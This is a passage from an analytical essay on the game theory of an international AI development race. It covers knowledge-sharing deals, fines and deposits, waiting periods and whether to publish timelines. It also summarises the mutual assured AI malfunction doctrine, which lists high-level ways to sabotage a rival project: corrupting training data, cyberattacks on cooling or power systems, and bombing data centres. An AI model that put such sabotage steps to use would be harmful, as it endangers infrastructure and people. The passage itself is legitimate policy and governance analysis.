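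Stafford and Trager compare this bargain with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons, including several that could have built them within about a decade, demanded something in return, and the final 1968 version promised them civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though alliances also help explain this. Some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes countries more likely to seek weapons, which is a serious concern for proposals to share AI research.

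Unlike the treaty, which left two superpowers that could still deter each other, the AI deal lets one state win. The deal survives the last round because the laggard has already accepted defeat, so all the leader could gain by a final betrayal is to keep its last discovery to itself. A state that expected the winner to dominate it might refuse such a deal no matter how far behind it was. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, also finds that the degree of hostility matters. When rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

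The knowledge-sharing deal also depends on nobody knowing which discovery will be the last. In the example, each period has a 40 percent chance of a discovery, and one discovery in ten is transformative, so the chance of a transformative discovery is a steady 4 percent per period. If both sides learned that the next discovery would end the race, the leader would have little reason to keep sharing. A laggard that expected to learn this in advance might start racing earlier.

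### Courts, fines and deposits

Within one country, a government can punish a company without racing against it. In June 2026, Amodei called for AI rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft before they can carry passengers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposal would require developers to publish risk reports at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. The government could fine them for false statements and block dangerous models.

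In the last round, the power to block a training run is more useful than the power to fine the company. In the example, a fine deters racing only if its size multiplied by the chance of collecting it is at least 25, and the government would have to collect it from a company that had just won. If officials can stop the training run, they can act while the company is still weaker than the state.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over when to use it, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. A government may also hesitate to stop its own leading company if it wants that company to beat a foreign rival.

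No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, but each country could place a deposit with a third party and lose it if it broke the agreement. The deposit should go to the honest side, as in Benoît and Krishna's bank account example, so that the honest side has no reason to forgive the breach. But a country would have to deposit at least 25 of its existing wealth to deter it from a breach worth 25, and if the breach would bring a decisive advantage, the deposit needed could exceed everything the country owns. The third party would also have to keep the money out of the winner's reach.

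Computing power might be a better deposit than money because a country that forfeited it would have less to race with. If inspectors detected a violation early enough, the country would immediately lose access to half its chips, and the penalty would take effect before the race was over.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can deter each other by threatening sabotage. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking total dominance could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data. It could then use computer viruses to attack cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres.

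Unlike grim trigger, sabotage punishes the winner before it can use its prize. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability m and destroys investments worth L to the country that raced. That country expects to gain 25(1 − m) and lose mL. If L is 10, the threat of sabotage deters racing when m is at least about 71 percent. If L is 50, m only has to be about 33 percent.

The threat can also be credible in the last round. A country that discovers its rival's breach too late to catch up stands to lose 35, including the shared loss. An attack with a 50 percent chance of success is then worth making if the country expects to lose less than 17.5 from attacking. But a war between nuclear powers could cause far greater losses, in which case the threat might not be credible.

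Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Protecting a model from theft, one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its training run, may also protect it from sabotage.

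Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hardening a large project against attack is impractical. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. States could also develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need to use bombs, build data centres far from cities, and set up joint off switches for projects.

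Even so, sabotage may become harder as the leader's AI improves. If both sides know that sabotage will stop working after a certain date, the last round in which it works becomes decisive. The leader then has a reason to hold out until that date, and the follower has a reason to attack before it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and think its main use is to delay superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections.

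### Finding out sooner

Embedded evaluators could shorten the detection lag, because they would see work that a company hasn't released. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But they can't tell Anthropic much about a foreign rival that doesn't admit them.

Computing power is easier to observe from outside because advanced AI needs large numbers of chips. Belfield suggests that data centres report how developers use them, and that an international agency monitor national rules. Hendrycks and colleagues would require a licence that records where each advanced chip goes. Inspectors could visit data centres and install tamper-evident cameras, and satellite images could reveal undeclared sites. AI systems might eventually inspect a project's code on site and protect its secrets by reporting only whether it was following the rules.

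The type of limit also affects how easily rivals can check it. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that become too capable for their safeguards. A cap leaves less room for argument, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. But inspectors can't detect a better training method by counting chips, and such a method could let a developer get ahead without exceeding its cap.

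Detection alone doesn't make restraint worthwhile in the last round. If inspectors report a rival's breach a month before that rival wins, the other side needs an effective response it can carry out in that month, such as cutting off the rival's access to chips or triggering a joint off-switch.

### Cutting the last step into smaller ones

Schelling advised dividing a large bargain into consecutive parts, which gives each side more chances to respond. Suppose the countries split the final advance into ten steps and inspect each other after every one. If the advantage from racing grows evenly, a country that breaches the agreement in one step gains about 2.5 instead of 25, so a deposit of 2.5 could deter it. Without a deposit or another penalty, a country would still gain by racing in the tenth step, and backward induction from there would undermine cooperation in the earlier steps. But developers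 might be more willing to forgo a gain of 2.5 than one of 25.

Dividing the work into steps helps only if the advantage is divided too. If the first nine of ten steps bring almost no advantage and the tenth brings a decisive one, dividing the work barely reduces the temptation to defect at the last step.

The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for much stronger models divides AI development in a similar way. A regulator could extend it. During that time, evaluators could study the model and rivals could respond before it helped to produce an even stronger one. Lifland estimates how much delay such waits would cause if developers applied them to every improvement:

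| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. In Lifland's model, a six-week pause in one large training run causes a delay of only two or three days if other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The repeated wait has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop between one model and the next.

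Lifland nevertheless considers 60 to 90 days too short. He thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so China would probably have to agree to slow down too. A company could also evade the rule by releasing many improvements, each too small to count as a much stronger model, or by secretly using the new model for research. Evaluators would need to check which models the company's researchers were using.

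The rule is also weak in the last round, because it only stops a company from using a model to build its successor, and a company whose model already gives it a decisive advantage doesn't need a successor. Waiting can make the approach to the final stage slower and easier to monitor, but another rule would have to control how the company used the final model.

### Should developers publish their timelines?

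If developers published when they expected the final stage, rivals could prepare for it together, but they might also learn exactly when to stop cooperating. The effect depends on what rivals learn from the publication.

News about who is ahead can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but take more risks if they learn they are close. The model used by Bova and colleagues shows why. With an e of 0.5, a known lead of 0.5 lets the winner be completely safe, while a known lead of 0.05 leaves only a 10 percent chance of avoiding disaster. On average, the race in that model is safest when nobody knows anyone's position.

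Stafford and Trager object that developers in such models choose only once and know exactly how much faster they must go to win. In a repeated race, rivals also need information to tell whether others are keeping an agreement. Hiding everyone's progress would remove one source of pressure but make a breach harder to punish.

The effect of forecasting when the final stage will arrive depends on who has the forecast and how precise it is. Restraint is harder to sustain when only one developer can foresee the final stage than when neither can. Publishing a broad forecast could therefore help by giving both developers the same information, especially if the final stage was probably far off. Publishing an exact date would do more harm, because both could reason backwards from it.

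Current public forecasts are closer to the first kind, since they differ by years or decades. Publishing them along with the evidence of danger probably does more good than harm. Developers who learn that others also fear the final stage may trust them more easily. But a forecast that the prize is near could lead a government that cares only about winning to speed up.

The hardest case is a company that privately knows its next model will be decisive. It can surprise its rivals by staying silent, but they may rush or attack if it announces when the model is due. Telling them is much safer if inspectors can already stop the training run, or if no single member of a joint project can use the model alone.
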